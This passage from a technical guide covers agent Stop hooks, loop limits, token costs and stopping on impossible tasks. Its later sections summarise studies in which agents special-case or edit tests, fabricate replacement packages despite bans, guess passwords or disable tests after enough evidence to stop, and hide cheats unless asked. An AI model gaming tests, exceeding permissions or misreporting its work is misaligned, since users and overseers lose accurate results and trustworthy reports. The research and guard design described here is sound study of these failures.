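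Cosmetic edits, by contrast, can keep the hook blocking forever. If the agent rewords a comment in each round, the diff is always new. An agent that switches `format_amount` to "1,000.00" in one round and back in the next also produces a hash that differs from the previous round's.

A second counter handles both cases. It counts the rounds since the number of failing tests last reached a new low, regardless of the diff. Switching the format back and forth leaves that number at one, so the counter keeps rising. This counter also works when a flaky test changes the list of failures by passing and failing at random. It needs a higher limit, perhaps six rounds, because a large repair can take several rounds before any test result improves. Neither counter distinguishes a hard task from an impossible one, so someone still needs to look at any turn that ends because a counter reached its limit.

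### Loops caused by a faulty hook

Mensch's team used Stop hooks as gates for steps that the agent kept skipping, such as finishing a review. Some gates kept blocking because of their own bugs. In one case, the gate read a file while the agent was still writing it. In another, the agent could write a bypass file to get past the gate, but the gate refreshed something else as it ran, so the bypass file had the older timestamp and the gate rejected it.

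The team added three recovery rules to the project's standing notes. One told the agent to update the bypass file's timestamp again before retrying. The team kept the rules for the time being, though Mensch calls them "band-aids" and expected the cap to prevent the worst case. But updating a timestamp normally takes a tool call, which resets Claude Code's count, so the current cap wouldn't end the loop if the agent followed this rule before every attempt.

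A better fix is to keep the gate from changing any file it uses for its decision. Anthropic documents a similar loop with the FileChanged event, which runs a hook whenever a watched file changes. Its example hook removes Windows line endings with a command that rewrites the file even if there is nothing to remove. Without a precise check for those line endings first, each rewrite triggers the hook again, forever. Claude Code's cap doesn't apply here, because the agent isn't trying to stop.

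On Windows, Anthropic's Ralph plugin could loop if the username contained a space. In SynapseAI's *ralph-loop plugin stop-hook causes infinite loop when Windows username contains spaces*, a summary of Claude Code issue 33633, every reply triggered the hook, the hook failed, and the error message prompted another reply. SynapseAI recommends four steps:

1. Set `"ralph-loop@claude-plugins-official"` to `false` in the settings, or remove the entry.
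2. Replace every copy of `stop-hook.sh` with a script that only exits with code 0.
3. Empty the plugin's `hooks.json`.
4. Restart the session, because the changes don't affect the one that is running.

SynapseAI doesn't explain why the failure made the agent continue. The hook itself may have failed because a shell split a path containing a space into two words. Under Claude Code's current rules, though, most failing hooks let the turn end. The plugin may have failed with an exit code that counted as a block, or the version in use may have treated errors differently. New hooks can avoid the splitting by using the `args` field, as in the bookkeeping hook's settings.

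Another fault on Windows had the opposite effect on the same plugin. Its script needs `jq`, which Windows doesn't include. The blog post *【实践记录】Windows 上 Ralph Loop 报错 jq* reports that users without `jq` got the message "Failed with non-blocking status code". An error of this kind lets the turn end, so the Ralph loop wouldn't have continued for these users. A hook's author therefore can't assume that a broken script will always block or always let the turn end.

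A loop can also be hard to stop when nothing is broken. The ticket *Ralph Loop has no completion condition* records three manual cancellations and reports that setting `active: false` in the state file didn't work. That fits osisdie's description of the plugin's script, in which no check reads an `active` field. Deleting the state file does stop the loop.

### Combining the guards and testing them

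For an unattended run, the bookkeeping script could go through the following steps in order:

1. If the agent is in plan mode or waiting for background work, let the turn end.
2. If Python can't import `pytest`, let the turn end with a `systemMessage` saying that the tests did not run.
3. Run the tests, and let the turn end if they pass.
4. If the script has already blocked a fixed number of times in this turn, let the turn end and name the failing tests. How high to set the number depends mainly on what further rounds cost.
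5. If either progress counter has reached its limit, do the same.
6. Otherwise, save the new counts and block.

The import check has to come before the test run because a missing `pytest` also produces exit code 1. It needs only a few lines:

```python
import importlib.util

if importlib.util.find_spec("pytest") is None:
    print(json.dumps({
        "systemMessage": "pytest is missing, so the tests did not run."
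    }))
    sys.exit(0)
```

The script checks its limits after running the tests, so the final message describes the current state of the project, and a repair in the last permitted round still counts as a success. Claude Code's cap can stay at eight in case the script miscounts. Codex may have no such cap, which makes the fixed number in step 4 more important there.

If the project has other Stop hooks, one of them may keep blocking after this script stops. Returning `continue` set to `false` ends the turn anyway, but it also overrides any hook that is blocking for a good reason. A team could return it only in step 4, and have the script simply stop blocking when a progress counter reaches its limit.

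The author can test most of this without an agent. The following command gives the script four attempts in a project where nothing changes:

```
for i in 1 2 3 4; do
  echo "attempt $i"
  echo '{"session_id": "trial-1", "stop_hook_active": true}' |
    python3 .claude/hooks/check_tests.py
done
```

With two tests failing and `k` set to 2, the first two attempts should print a block and the last two a `systemMessage`. Each new trial needs a new `session_id`, or the script will load the old counts. Three variations are worth trying:

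- Editing a source file between two attempts should set the count of unchanged rounds back to zero.
- Adding a comment before every attempt should defeat the first progress counter, so that the second one or the fixed number ends the loop.
- Running the script with a Python installation that has no `pytest` should produce the message from step 2 at the first attempt.

A live trial then shows how the installed version of Claude Code counts. In an empty test project, the author temporarily uses this as the Stop hook's command, without an `args` field:

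```
echo "The check has not passed." >&2; exit 2
```

The author asks the agent to reply only with "done" and to call no tools, whatever the hook returns. If the agent complies, the turn should end at its ninth reply, with the warning about the cap. In a second session, the author asks the agent to run `git status` before every reply. If this turn also ends at the ninth reply, tool calls don't reset the installed version's count of blocks. If the turn continues, tool calls do reset the count, and the author has to press Esc to end the turn.

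For the last trial, the author restores the real script and uses a copy of the bookkeeping library that still contains the two contradictory tests. The author asks the agent to make all 40 tests pass, then watches without typing anything. The turn should end by itself, with a message that names the failing test.

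## Deciding how many further turns are worth paying for

The script for unattended runs lets the turn end after a fixed number of blocks, which its author has to choose. Each block adds the cost of another round of work. That money is well spent if the round has a fair chance of finishing the task, and wasted if the work is already correct or can never be made correct. Two studies from November 2026 found that agents do a lot of work after they have solved a problem, which is hard to reconcile with the premise of Stop hooks, that agents stop too soon.

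### Work after the first correct patch

*Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) measured how long agents keep working after they have solved a problem. It used SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software issues. The agent gets a repository and an issue description, and hidden tests score its patch, the changes it leaves in the code. The researchers saved the patch after every step and ran the hidden tests on each version only after the run ended, so the results couldn't influence the agent.

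They tested five models in a harness called OpenHands, and one of them in a second harness as well. These are the medians for solved runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python tasks:

| Model | Steps after the first correct patch | Share of the run |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Qwen3-Coder | 16 | 35% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | 57 | 60% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6 | 36% |

The shares were similar on 300 tasks in nine programming languages, at 37% for Qwen3-Coder and 54% for Laguna-XS.2. In 38% to 82% of the runs that reached a correct patch, depending on the model and benchmark, the first edit to the source code was already correct.

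After that, agents mostly checked their work. Running tests, writing new ones and building the project took 48% to 63% of the remaining steps, and reading the code took another 15% to 29%. In 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached a correct patch, a later edit broke it and the agent submitted a wrong one.

The agents had to do some checking to find out whether a patch was correct, so this doesn't mean that they should have stopped at the first correct one. The percentages also cover only successful runs. Qwen3-Coder solved 43.8% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, and we can't use the time it spent after a correct patch to judge the runs in which it stopped with a wrong one.

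A Stop hook can't recover these steps either, because the agent has already done the extra checking by the time the hook runs. If the hook blocks an agent whose work is correct, it adds to that checking.

### Stopping once the tests have passed twice

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, looked for a stopping rule that uses only what the agent can see. (This is not the Yang team that studied work reports.) They recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified tasks, using the mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent harnesses. A rule that only ends a run changes nothing before that point, so they could apply each rule to the recordings to see which patch the agent would have submitted and what the run would have cost.

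Their main rule stops the agent when its own tests have passed twice on the same patch. On 386 new runs of Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent, the rule cut the cost by 22.8% and lowered the share of solved tasks by 1.0 percentage point. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points, but the result was too uncertain to rule out a larger one. Stopping at the first pass cut the cost by 24% to 31%, but lowered the share of solved tasks by up to 3.9 points.

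The same model behaved differently in SWE-agent. The rule saved 54.2% of the cost there but lost 2.8 points, because the extra work was more useful. Between the first passing test and the end of the run, 24 wrong patches became correct and only three correct ones broke. Yang and colleagues split the loss into three factors:

```
loss = share of runs the rule stops
     × share of those whose patch would still have changed
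     × net share of those changes that repair the patch
```

For SWE-agent this is 0.88 × 0.40 × 0.08, or about 2.8 points. In mini-SWE-agent the third factor was similar, at 0.07, but only 10% of the stopped runs would have changed their patch, so there was much less to lose. With another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired. Stopping it after two passes saved 13.5% and raised its score by 0.9 points.

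Anyone with a log of past sessions can measure the first two factors. Measuring the third requires a reliable way to judge whether the work was correct, and an agent's own tests aren't reliable enough. In about 30% of the runs where a test passed, the patch at that point failed the hidden tests.

The researchers also tried leaving the decision to the agent. They asked Qwen3.6-27B at its first passing test whether it would submit now. It answered "SUBMIT" in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, and usually ran another check instead of answering. But in 61% to 72% of the cases where it continued, its patch already passed the hidden tests. An instruction to submit as soon as the relevant tests pass did little better, saving 8.4%.

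The same model was also cautious when used as a separate judge in a fresh context, given the issue, the current patch, and the passing test's command and output. It marked 160 of 272 correct patches as needing more work. Following its verdicts saved 14.0%, compared with 20.8% for the rule that counts passes, and both had the same small loss of solved tasks.

When a hook uses a model to decide whether the agent may stop, a request for more work on a finished task blocks the stop and adds a round. The rates may not carry over to `/goal`, whose evaluator reads the whole conversation and checks a condition set by the user. But they are a reason to ask the evaluator whether the output contains "40 passed" after the last edit, rather than whether the work is ready. Yang and colleagues also tested only open models, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, so the rates for the leading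 commercial models could be quite different.

### How agents can stop both too late and too soon

A SWE-bench task is usually one repair, and one edit often completes it. Tasks in LoopsBench, the benchmark of long programming jobs, have between two and 817 separately testable parts, and an agent gets credit for a task only if all of them work at the end. An agent can test one part five times, never start on another, and so get no credit.

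The agent in the bookkeeping example did this on a small scale when it reran only `test_rounding` before trying to stop. It ran the test too late to help with the rounding, and that test alone couldn't show what was left to do.

LoopsBench instructs the agent to continue until it has implemented every requirement, and not to stop at the first passing check. Even so, using an outer loop to send Claude Code with Opus 4.7 back to work raised the number of completed tasks from 19 to 28 of 112, and the average share of tests passed from 41% to 53%. So agents do stop before finishing tasks like these, even when the prompt tells them not to.

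It is less clear how much of the gain a Stop hook would produce. In Li and colleagues' setup, each round (three by default) starts a new session in the same project, with a newly derived list of the remaining work. A Stop hook continues the same conversation and gives the agent a reason to continue, so the agent has different context and receives different feedback.

It is also uncertain how many tokens the gain required. With the outer loop, Claude Code and Opus 4.7 used an average of 6.91 million billed tokens per task, or about 774 million for all 112. Li and colleagues don't give a figure without the loop. The loop used at most 86 million tokens for each of the nine extra tasks, and must have used fewer because the total includes the first round.

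Repeating the whole attempt helped less than continuing it. Given three tries at each task, with the outer loop in every try, the same agent solved 30 tasks at least once, two more than with one try. The comparison isn't fair, because the tasks left after the first try were presumably harder, but it suggests that a second full attempt is poor value for money on this benchmark.

Li and colleagues also ran several products that keep an agent going:

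| Loop | Model, from the run's name | Tasks completed |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code's dynamic workflows, which divide the work among many agents | Opus 4.8 | 24.11% of 112 |
| Codex goals | GPT-5.5 | 20.59% of 102 |
| Claude Code's `/goal` | Opus 4.6 | 17.65% of 102 |
| Ralph loop | Opus 4.7 | 7.84% of 102 |

`/goal` scored more than twice as high as Ralph, but these results can't be used to rank them because the runs used different models, numbers of tasks and settings. Li and colleagues themselves say that the comparison isn't controlled. The Ralph run even scored below the 16.96% that Claude Code reached with the same model and no outer loop, so something other than continuation must have held it back.

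None of these studies isolates the effect of a Stop hook. A study that did would run the same model and harness on the same tasks, switch the hook on for half of the runs, and score the results with hidden tests. It would also let the runs without the hook use as many tokens, because otherwise a gain could come from the extra tokens alone.

### What another round costs

The harness sends the history again with every model call, so a long session pays for its early rounds many times. Suppose a session starts with *c* tokens, each round adds *d*, and a round is a single model call. Then *n* rounds read this many input tokens:

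```
c + (c + d) + (c + 2d) + ... + (c + (n-1)d)  =  nc + d·n(n-1)/2
```

With *c* = 30,000, *d* = 15,000 and *n* = 20, the total is 3.45 million. The second term, which grows with the square of the number of rounds, accounts for 2.85 million of that. With 20 fresh starts, as in Huntley's shell loop, the total would be 20 × 30,000 = 600,000.

Prices differ between models and change often, so the amounts below use a price of $5 per million input tokens and scale in proportion to it. The input costs $17.25 for the long session and $3.00 for the fresh starts.

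**Caching** removes most of that difference. Providers keep a recent request in processed form for a while and charge less for the part that the next request repeats. Yang and colleagues priced cached tokens at a tenth of the price of new ones, and this estimate does the same. In the long session, the first call contains 30,000 new tokens and each later call adds 15,000, so the total is 315,000 new tokens and 3,135,000 cached ones. The input then costs $3.14, almost the same as for the fresh starts.

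The saving depends on the cache not expiring between calls. By round 20 the session holds 315,000 tokens, and a call that reads them costs about $0.23 if all but the newest are cached. If the hook runs a test suite that takes longer than the provider keeps the cache, the same call costs $1.58.

The difference returns when the agent makes **several calls per round**, as it usually needs to. If each round takes ten calls and each call adds 1,500 tokens, the agent makes 200 calls in the long session and reads almost 36 million tokens. Nearly all of them are cached, but there are so many that they make up most of the bill.

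**Compaction** keeps the history from growing this far. It is also necessary here because 315,000 tokens wouldn't fit in the context window of about 170,000 that Huntley worked with. The figures in the table are for a harness that summarises the history once, after round 10, and continues from 40,000 tokens.

**Re-reading files** is what fresh starts pay instead. A new agent has to find its way back into the code before it can continue.

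| Assumptions | One session of 20 rounds | 20 fresh starts |
| :- | :- | :- |
| One call per round, no caching | $17.25 | $3.00 |
| One call per round, caching | $3.14 | $3.00 |
| Ten calls per round, no caching | $179.25 | $36.75 |
| Ten calls per round, caching | $19.40 | $7.59 |
| The same, with one compaction | $12.67 | $7.59 |
| The same, and each new agent re-reads 20,000 tokens of files | $12.67 | $11.19 |

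In the last case the two forms cost nearly the same, and they would cost the same if each new agent had to re-read about 28,000 tokens, which is not much for a large codebase. The simple comparison of 3.45 million tokens with 0.6 million therefore overstates the case for fresh starts, at least when the provider caches prompts.

Output tokens add to the cost in both forms. Yang and colleagues priced them at four times the rate for new input, which would be $20 per million here. At 3,000 output tokens a round, twenty rounds add $1.20.

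The important figure for a Stop hook is the price of the next round, which rises during a session, so blocking late costs more than blocking early. With ten calls per round, and with caching and output included, the second round of the long session costs about $0.39 and the tenth $0.99.

### Limits on rounds, time, tokens and money

A user can limit each of these, but the available limits count different things and end the work in different ways.

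| Limit | What it counts | What happens at the limit |
| :- | :- | :- |
| A counter in the hook's script | Blocks in this turn | The turn ends, and the script can name the failing tests |
| A turn or time clause in a `/goal` condition | Turns or time, as the agent reports them | The evaluator should let the agent stop |
| `--max-turns` in Claude Code | Replies from the model | Claude Code exits with an error |
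| `--max-budget-usd` in Claude Code | Dollars spent on model calls | Claude Code stops |
| The token budget of a Codex goal | Tokens spent on the goal | The agent sums up its progress |
| Codex's rollout budget | Weighted tokens, including those of subagents | Codex aborts the turn |

A limit on rounds is the easiest to understand but is a poor guide to cost, because one round may take two model calls and the next fifty. A time limit has a similar weakness, since an hour may contain three hundred calls or one slow test suite, but it suits a user who needs the result by morning. Most people want to control how much money they spend, and a token limit can substitute for a spending limit only if it weights the tokens sensibly.

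Claude Code has two command-line limits, and both work only with `-p`, according to a copy of Anthropic's *CLI reference*. `--max-turns` counts turns in Anthropic's narrow sense, so a limit of 20 would end a session after two rounds if each round made ten calls. An example in Anthropic's *Getting started* sets the limit to 3, which is enough for a question but not for a repair.

A clause such as "or stop after 20 turns" is less exact, because the agent or the evaluator may miscount. It is also harder to check after a break. Anthropic notes that when a user resumes a session, Claude Code restores an active goal but resets its turn count, timer and token count to zero. If the goal had already run for 20 turns, the status display shows three after the 23rd. A clause is good enough to stop a session that drags on, but a user who must not exceed a limit needs the harness to enforce it.

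`/goal` also works with `-p`, which runs the whole loop in a single command. That makes it possible to combine a goal with a limit in dollars:

```
claude -p --max-budget-usd 5.00 "/goal all 40 tests pass and no file in tests/ has changed"
```

In Codex, a goal can have a token budget. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026) traces how this worked in the code from April. Codex stores the budget with the goal, along with the tokens and seconds used so far, and updates the totals after each tool call. When the token total crosses the budget, Codex changes the goal's status to `budget_limited` and adds a message about the limit to the running turn. It adds this message only once, and omits it if the agent has just completed the goal.

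When the budget runs out, OpenAI says that the agent should stop substantive work, summarise its progress and any blockers, and name the next useful step. OpenAI also stresses that reaching the budget isn't the same as completing the goal. For the bookkeeping library, a good summary would give the user something for their money even though the condition doesn't hold. The agent would report that 39 of 40 tests pass, that the last one expects a different format from `test_plain_amount`, and that the user has to choose between the two formats.

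The agent can also tell when it is nearing the limit. According to Vaughan, the prompt that starts each continuation shows the elapsed time, the tokens used, the total budget and how much of it remains. An agent with few tokens left can then finish a repair instead of starting another.

Replacing the goal with a new objective resets the token count to zero, but changing only the budget does not. Codex updates the count after tool calls, so a goal can go somewhat over its budget before the message arrives, and the summary then uses more tokens.

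Codex also has a stricter limit, the rollout budget, which was added in version 0.142.0 and counts the tokens of all threads in a goal or session (Vaughan, 2026, *Beyond Token Budgets*). Codex reminds the model when the budget is running low and aborts the turn when it runs out. An aborted turn has no closing summary, so a user who sets both limits should leave enough room between them for the goal's wrap-up.

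A rollout budget can give input and output tokens different weights. *Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example with a limit of 500,000 tokens, where a `sampling_token_weight` of 1.0 counts output in full and a `prefill_token_weight` of 0.1 counts input at a tenth. Over 20 rounds, the session with one call per round uses 3.45 million input tokens and 60,000 output tokens. With these weights that counts as 405,000 tokens, which is within the budget. With both weights at 1.0, the same budget would run out in round 7.

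Other tools count tokens differently. Nuko Nova Dynamics' *Budgets and caps*, the documentation of a community plugin for Claude Code, says that the plugin's token budget excludes everything the model reads from the cache, on the grounds that these tokens don't bill new context. But in the session with ten calls per round and no compaction, cached tokens account for $17.76 of the $19.40 input cost, and this budget would count none of them. A user who moves a budget of 500,000 tokens from one tool to another may get a very different amount of work.

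### Setting a budget from the value of the task

Another round is worth paying for if its chance of finishing the task, multiplied by what the finished task is worth, exceeds its cost:

```
chance that the next round succeeds × value of the finished task > cost of the next round
```

If a finished repair saves a developer $20 of work and the next round costs $0.50, the round is worth paying for when its chance of finishing the repair is above 2.5%. That chance falls with each failed round, because each failure is evidence that the task is harder than it looked, or impossible. A generous limit can therefore waste money, even though most rounds look cheap by this measure.

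A simple model shows how fast the chance falls. Suppose a team's experience is that 80% of its tasks are possible, and that on a possible task each round has a 40% chance of success. The first round then succeeds with a chance of 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. After *k* failed rounds, the chance that the task is possible at all is

```
0.8 × 0.6^k / (0.8 × 0.6^k + 0.2)
```

and the next round's chance of success is 40% of that. The table sets this against the rising price of a round in the session with ten calls per round, for a task worth $20.

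| Failed rounds so far | Cost of the next round | Chance it needs | Chance it has |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| 0 | $0.44 | 2.2% | 32% |
| 2 | $0.46 | 2.3% | 24% |
| 4 | $0.61 | 3.1% | 14% |
| 6 | $0.76 | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| 7 | $0.84 | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The seventh round is worth its price, but the eighth isn't. Since the chance keeps falling and the price keeps rising, no later round is worth it either. The hook should therefore allow seven rounds, which means six blocks.

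A task worth $200 justifies about twelve rounds, so multiplying the value by ten adds only five rounds. The limit is more sensitive to how often a round succeeds. If achievable tasks usually need many small steps, the chance of success per round is lower but falls more slowly, so the right limit is higher. The model also treats each round as either a success or a failure. If a round reduces the number of failing tests from 12 to 7, it has made progress, and the next round's chance of success should be set higher than the table shows. The hook's progress counters account for this by ending sessions that have stalled and letting improving ones continue.

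The two percentages are invented, and a team should replace them with its own. For each session, the hook's script can log how many times it blocked the agent from stopping and whether the tests eventually passed. After a few dozen sessions, the team can count how many of the sessions that failed four times succeeded on the fifth round, and if none did, the limit is too high.

Two published results give a rough idea of what to expect, and both are well below the 32% in the example. In LoopsBench, 93 tasks were unfinished without the outer loop, and the loop completed the equivalent of nine more, or about 10%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, when a run failed, a second, independent run of the same task succeeded 16% of the time. Both results come from hard benchmarks, where a second try is less likely to succeed than it would be on a forgotten step in everyday work.

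Yang and colleagues also calculated when an extra check is worthwhile. In SWE-agent, waiting for one more passing test, up to the fourth, was worthwhile if a solved task was worth more than 0.8 to 8.4 million tokens, depending on which pass it was, or about $4 to $42 at $5 per million tokens. In mini-SWE-agent, where later work seldom changed the patch, waiting was rarely worthwhile at any realistic value of a solved task. The right budget for a given model therefore depends on the harness.

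Further work can also do damage, as it did in the 1% to 8% of runs that lost a correct patch. A careful calculation would subtract the chance of damage times the cost of repairing it. It is easier to make the damage reversible by having the agent commit whenever more tests pass than before. The user can then go back to the best version.

A fixed limit works best as a backstop. Yang and colleagues tested a rule from earlier research that stops runs at the length that three quarters of them stay under. It cut costs by 13% to 21%, but lowered the share of tasks solved by 8 to 16 percentage points because it discarded the work of the runs it stopped. When they let those runs submit their current patch, the loss was at most 4.3 points. A limit should therefore preserve the agent's work and be high enough that most sessions end before reaching it.

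For the bookkeeping library, seven rounds cost about $3.90 in total. The hook's script can count the six blocks, with a limit in dollars behind it in case the script miscounts:

```
claude -p --max-budget-usd 5.00 --max-turns 100 \
  "Make all 40 tests pass without editing them. Commit after each repair."
```

Seven rounds of ten calls use 70 of the 100 turns, so the hook's limit should end the run before Claude Code's turn limit does. The hook allows the run to end only after the agent has written a closing report. If Claude Code reaches one of its own limits in the middle of a repair, the user may find only the commits and no report.

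## Letting the agent stop when the task cannot be done

After two repairs, 39 of the bookkeeping library's 40 tests pass, and the remaining test contradicts `test_plain_amount`. Even if the agent explains the contradiction, the hook's script keeps blocking its attempts to stop until a limit on blocks, progress or money ends the run. The user then gets the same message as after a failed attempt at a hard but solvable bug.

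The agent can end the run sooner by editing a test or writing code that detects which test is calling it. If the check relies on the agent's own words, as a completion promise does, the agent can falsely claim that all 40 tests pass.

Five studies from 2026 gave agents tasks that they couldn't complete. None of the studies used a Stop hook, so they show how agents behave on such tasks, but not how that behaviour would change if a hook blocked them from stopping.

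### Tests that no correct code can pass

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested three Claude models on small programming problems from ImpossibleBench, an existing benchmark that alters tests so that no correct solution can pass and any agent that does pass has cheated. Each problem has two versions, one in which a single test expects a wrong value and one in which two tests contradict each other. The agents had no Stop hook, but their `submit` tool returned the test results and allowed three tries, which is similar to a hook with a low limit.

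Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 impossible tasks (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). They passed by writing code that treated the faulty test's input as a special case. No model passed a task with contradictory tests, because one special case can't satisfy both tests.

In the bookkeeping library, the two tests contradict each other. A special case for the amount 1000 can't make both pass, because both use that amount. An agent would be more likely to add one if a single test expected a wrong invoice total. But Ghosh's problems each involve one function, and ImpossibleBench found that agents working on whole repositories also edited the tests.

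Ghosh then added one sentence to Sonnet's standing instructions and repeated 60 of the tasks with a wrong value.

| Added sentence | Tasks on which Sonnet cheated |
| :- | :- |
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the transcript | 8 of 60 |
| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 of 60 |

Sonnet still solved 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks with each sentence, compared with 29 without one. In a later run, the instructions also offered a second shell, falsely described as unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on 4 of the 60 tasks, but never through that shell. The plain prohibition worked best even though it doesn't mention an observer, so the risk of being caught probably isn't the whole explanation.

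The warning has to come early, because a hook that first mentions the rule in its reason for blocking the stop would be too late for many of the cheats Ghosh analysed. Across all three models, half of the 55 cheats came by the agent's fourth reply, and in 16 cases the agent wrote the special case before running any test.

When Ghosh asked for a final report, the agent admitted the special case in all 55 runs. Without that question, Sonnet and Opus had mentioned it in none of their 52 runs. A Stop hook could ask the same question when the tests first pass by returning `additionalContext` once, which would add one reply. Nobody has tested the question in a hook, and Ghosh's wording invited an admission by asking for anything the user should know.

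### A rule, a way out, or both

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) tested agents on setting up repositories that needed an unobtainable package, such as one on a company's private server. The tests could pass only if the agent invented a replacement or changed the tests. Qwen3.5-Plus, running in an existing setup system called SetupX, cheated in all 16 runs without a rule against replacements and in 15 of 24 runs with an explicit ban in the prompt. Some agents quoted the ban, then wrote the fake package anyway and described it as part of the setup.

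Matter also built a small agent without a Stop hook to test different combinations of rules and exits. Each figure is the number of runs, out of 16, in which the agent cheated.

| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| :- | :- | :- |
| An instruction to make the tests pass | 16 | 16 |
| The same, with a tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The reporting tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
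| The tool and the policy, with a ban on replacement packages added | 2 | 0 |
| A direct instruction to stop and explain, with the ban | 3 | 0 |
| That instruction, and a reporting tool that ends the run | 0 | 0 |

Neither model used the reporting tool when it wasn't told which behaviour to avoid. With the direct instruction, Qwen mostly stopped cheating, but 13 of its 16 runs continued to the 60-step limit. When submitting a report ended the run, 15 of 16 runs ended that way. The samples are too small to distinguish between the last three rows for Qwen, but an agent seems to need both an instruction that names the behaviour to avoid and a way to end the run.

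Another setup system in the study, Repo2Run, is closer to a Stop hook because it reminds the agent after every step to pass the tests. Qwen cheated in 13 of 16 runs there, even with the ban and a proper reporting tool. When Matter removed the reminder and replaced the prompt with a less insistent one, Qwen cheated in none and reported the problem in all 16. We can't tell which change made the difference. But a hook's reason also repeats the demand for passing tests, so it should say every time that the agent may stop and report that the task can't be done.

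### Working on after the evidence is in

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into the environments of 102 solvable repair tasks, for example by making the source files read-only. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had enough evidence to show that it needed outside help. With a read-only file, that could be the step where the agent checked the file's owner after an edit was refused. There was no Stop hook, and the agents could end the run at any time and mark the work as unverified.

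The researchers tested eight models. When only outside help could remove the fault, the models collected sufficient evidence in 98.6% of runs, after 7.5 steps on average. In most of those runs, they then kept working. The researchers repeated the runs with a tool called `escalate_to_human` and instructions for using it.

| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
| :- | :- | :- |
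| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that continued until the harness stopped them | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with at least one unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

The unsafe requests included guessing passwords, reading protected credentials and disabling tests. With these faults, every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop. A hook that lets the agent stop only when the task succeeds would keep it working past that point.

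Some models rarely used the tool; Qwen3-Coder-30B escalated in only 19.7% of the runs with a lasting fault. Chen and colleagues therefore added a monitor to the harness, which detected failure patterns and reminded the agent to consider what work was still possible. On a separate set of tasks, the monitor raised the same model's escalation rate from 16.3% to 42.5%, and the model still solved about as many fault-free tasks. A Stop hook could give a similar reminder, but only once the agent tries to end its turn.

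Agents can also miss an obstacle visible from the start. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed necessary tools from 1,036 general tasks, such as the payment tool from a task that involved paying. The tasks didn't involve coding or a Stop hook. The researchers instructed nine models to judge first whether each task was feasible, but the models wrongly continued in 23.5% to 73.9% of cases, depending on the model. When one model planned the work and another carried it out, this rate was between 2.6% and 19.6%. Continuing until the task failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as stopping early.

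These rates are hard to interpret because the results are inconsistent. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 223 tasks, and the paper also lists 223 impossible tasks that it completed correctly. If both numbers are right, none of its continuations failed, yet the paper reports how many tokens failures used. Some of the answers may have come from memory, since the tasks were adapted from public benchmarks.

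### Forged permission and the wording of the instruction

*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) studied what makes an agent edit a forbidden test instead of stopping. Each of its seven repair tasks contained a real bug and a contradictory test. Three models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, learned of the contradiction at the start. The study did not use a Stop hook.

No model edited a test in runs with only the contradiction, or in runs where it also read that another agent had edited the test, whether or not that change had been reverted as a violation. The only three edits came after the model read a forged message saying that a person had authorised them. Sol made two of them in seven runs with a shell and an editor, but none in seven runs where it had to submit each change as a formal patch. Gemini made the third under a different prompt and then undid it. With two to seven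 runs per combination, these differences could easily be due to chance.

An agent could also mistakenly treat a hook's reason as permission, so "Do whatever it takes to pass all 40 tests" would be a bad reason for this library.

The instruction also affected whether Fable reported the problem to a human. With Zhang's own prompt, it did so in every run. With a prompt adapted from ImpossibleBench, which included an instruction to stop if the tests were flawed, it never used the action for reporting to a human in seven runs with no further information. An instruction for a blocked task should therefore ask the agent to report the problem as well as permit it to stop.

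### The exits in `/goal`, Codex and Ralph loops

The evaluator of Claude Code's `/goal` can return "impossible" if it judges that the condition can never hold. According to Anthropic, Claude Code then clears the goal and records it as failed, together with the evaluator's reason. The evaluator receives only the conversation. If two test assertions contradict each other and the agent writes only that one test still fails, the evaluator will probably return "not yet met". The agent has to show both assertions and the result of a full test run to make the contradiction visible.

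If Claude Code's cap on continuations without a tool call ends the loop first, the goal remains set, and evaluation resumes after the user's next message. If the obstacle is still there, the user has to clear or replace the goal before sending that message.

It is less clear which verdict fits a task that only needs a password, because the user could still supply one. A condition can cover this case explicitly:

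```
/goal All 40 tests pass and no file in tests/ has changed, or Claude has
shown what blocks the work, what it tried and what it needs from me.
```

If the agent meets the second half, the evaluator should return "met", and Claude Code records the goal as achieved, so the user has to read the final message to find out whether the tests pass.

Codex lets the agent mark a goal as blocked. *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, a reading of Codex's source code from June 2026, shows that the agent can set a goal's status only to "complete" or "blocked". The prompt permits "blocked" only after the same obstacle has lasted at least three consecutive turns. A copy of the tool's description published by CSDN adds that the user's original turn counts as one of the three, and that the agent must be unable to make meaningful progress without the user or an outside change. If the user resumes a blocked goal,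 the count starts again.

The rule is in the model's instructions, and neither source shows code in Codex that counts the turns. The first two claims fail in the article's demonstration, but that is the author's simulation. Some versions may not have the status, because OpenAI's guide to goals lists only active, paused, complete and budget-limited. Anyone who relies on the status can check for it in the installed version's description of `update_goal`.

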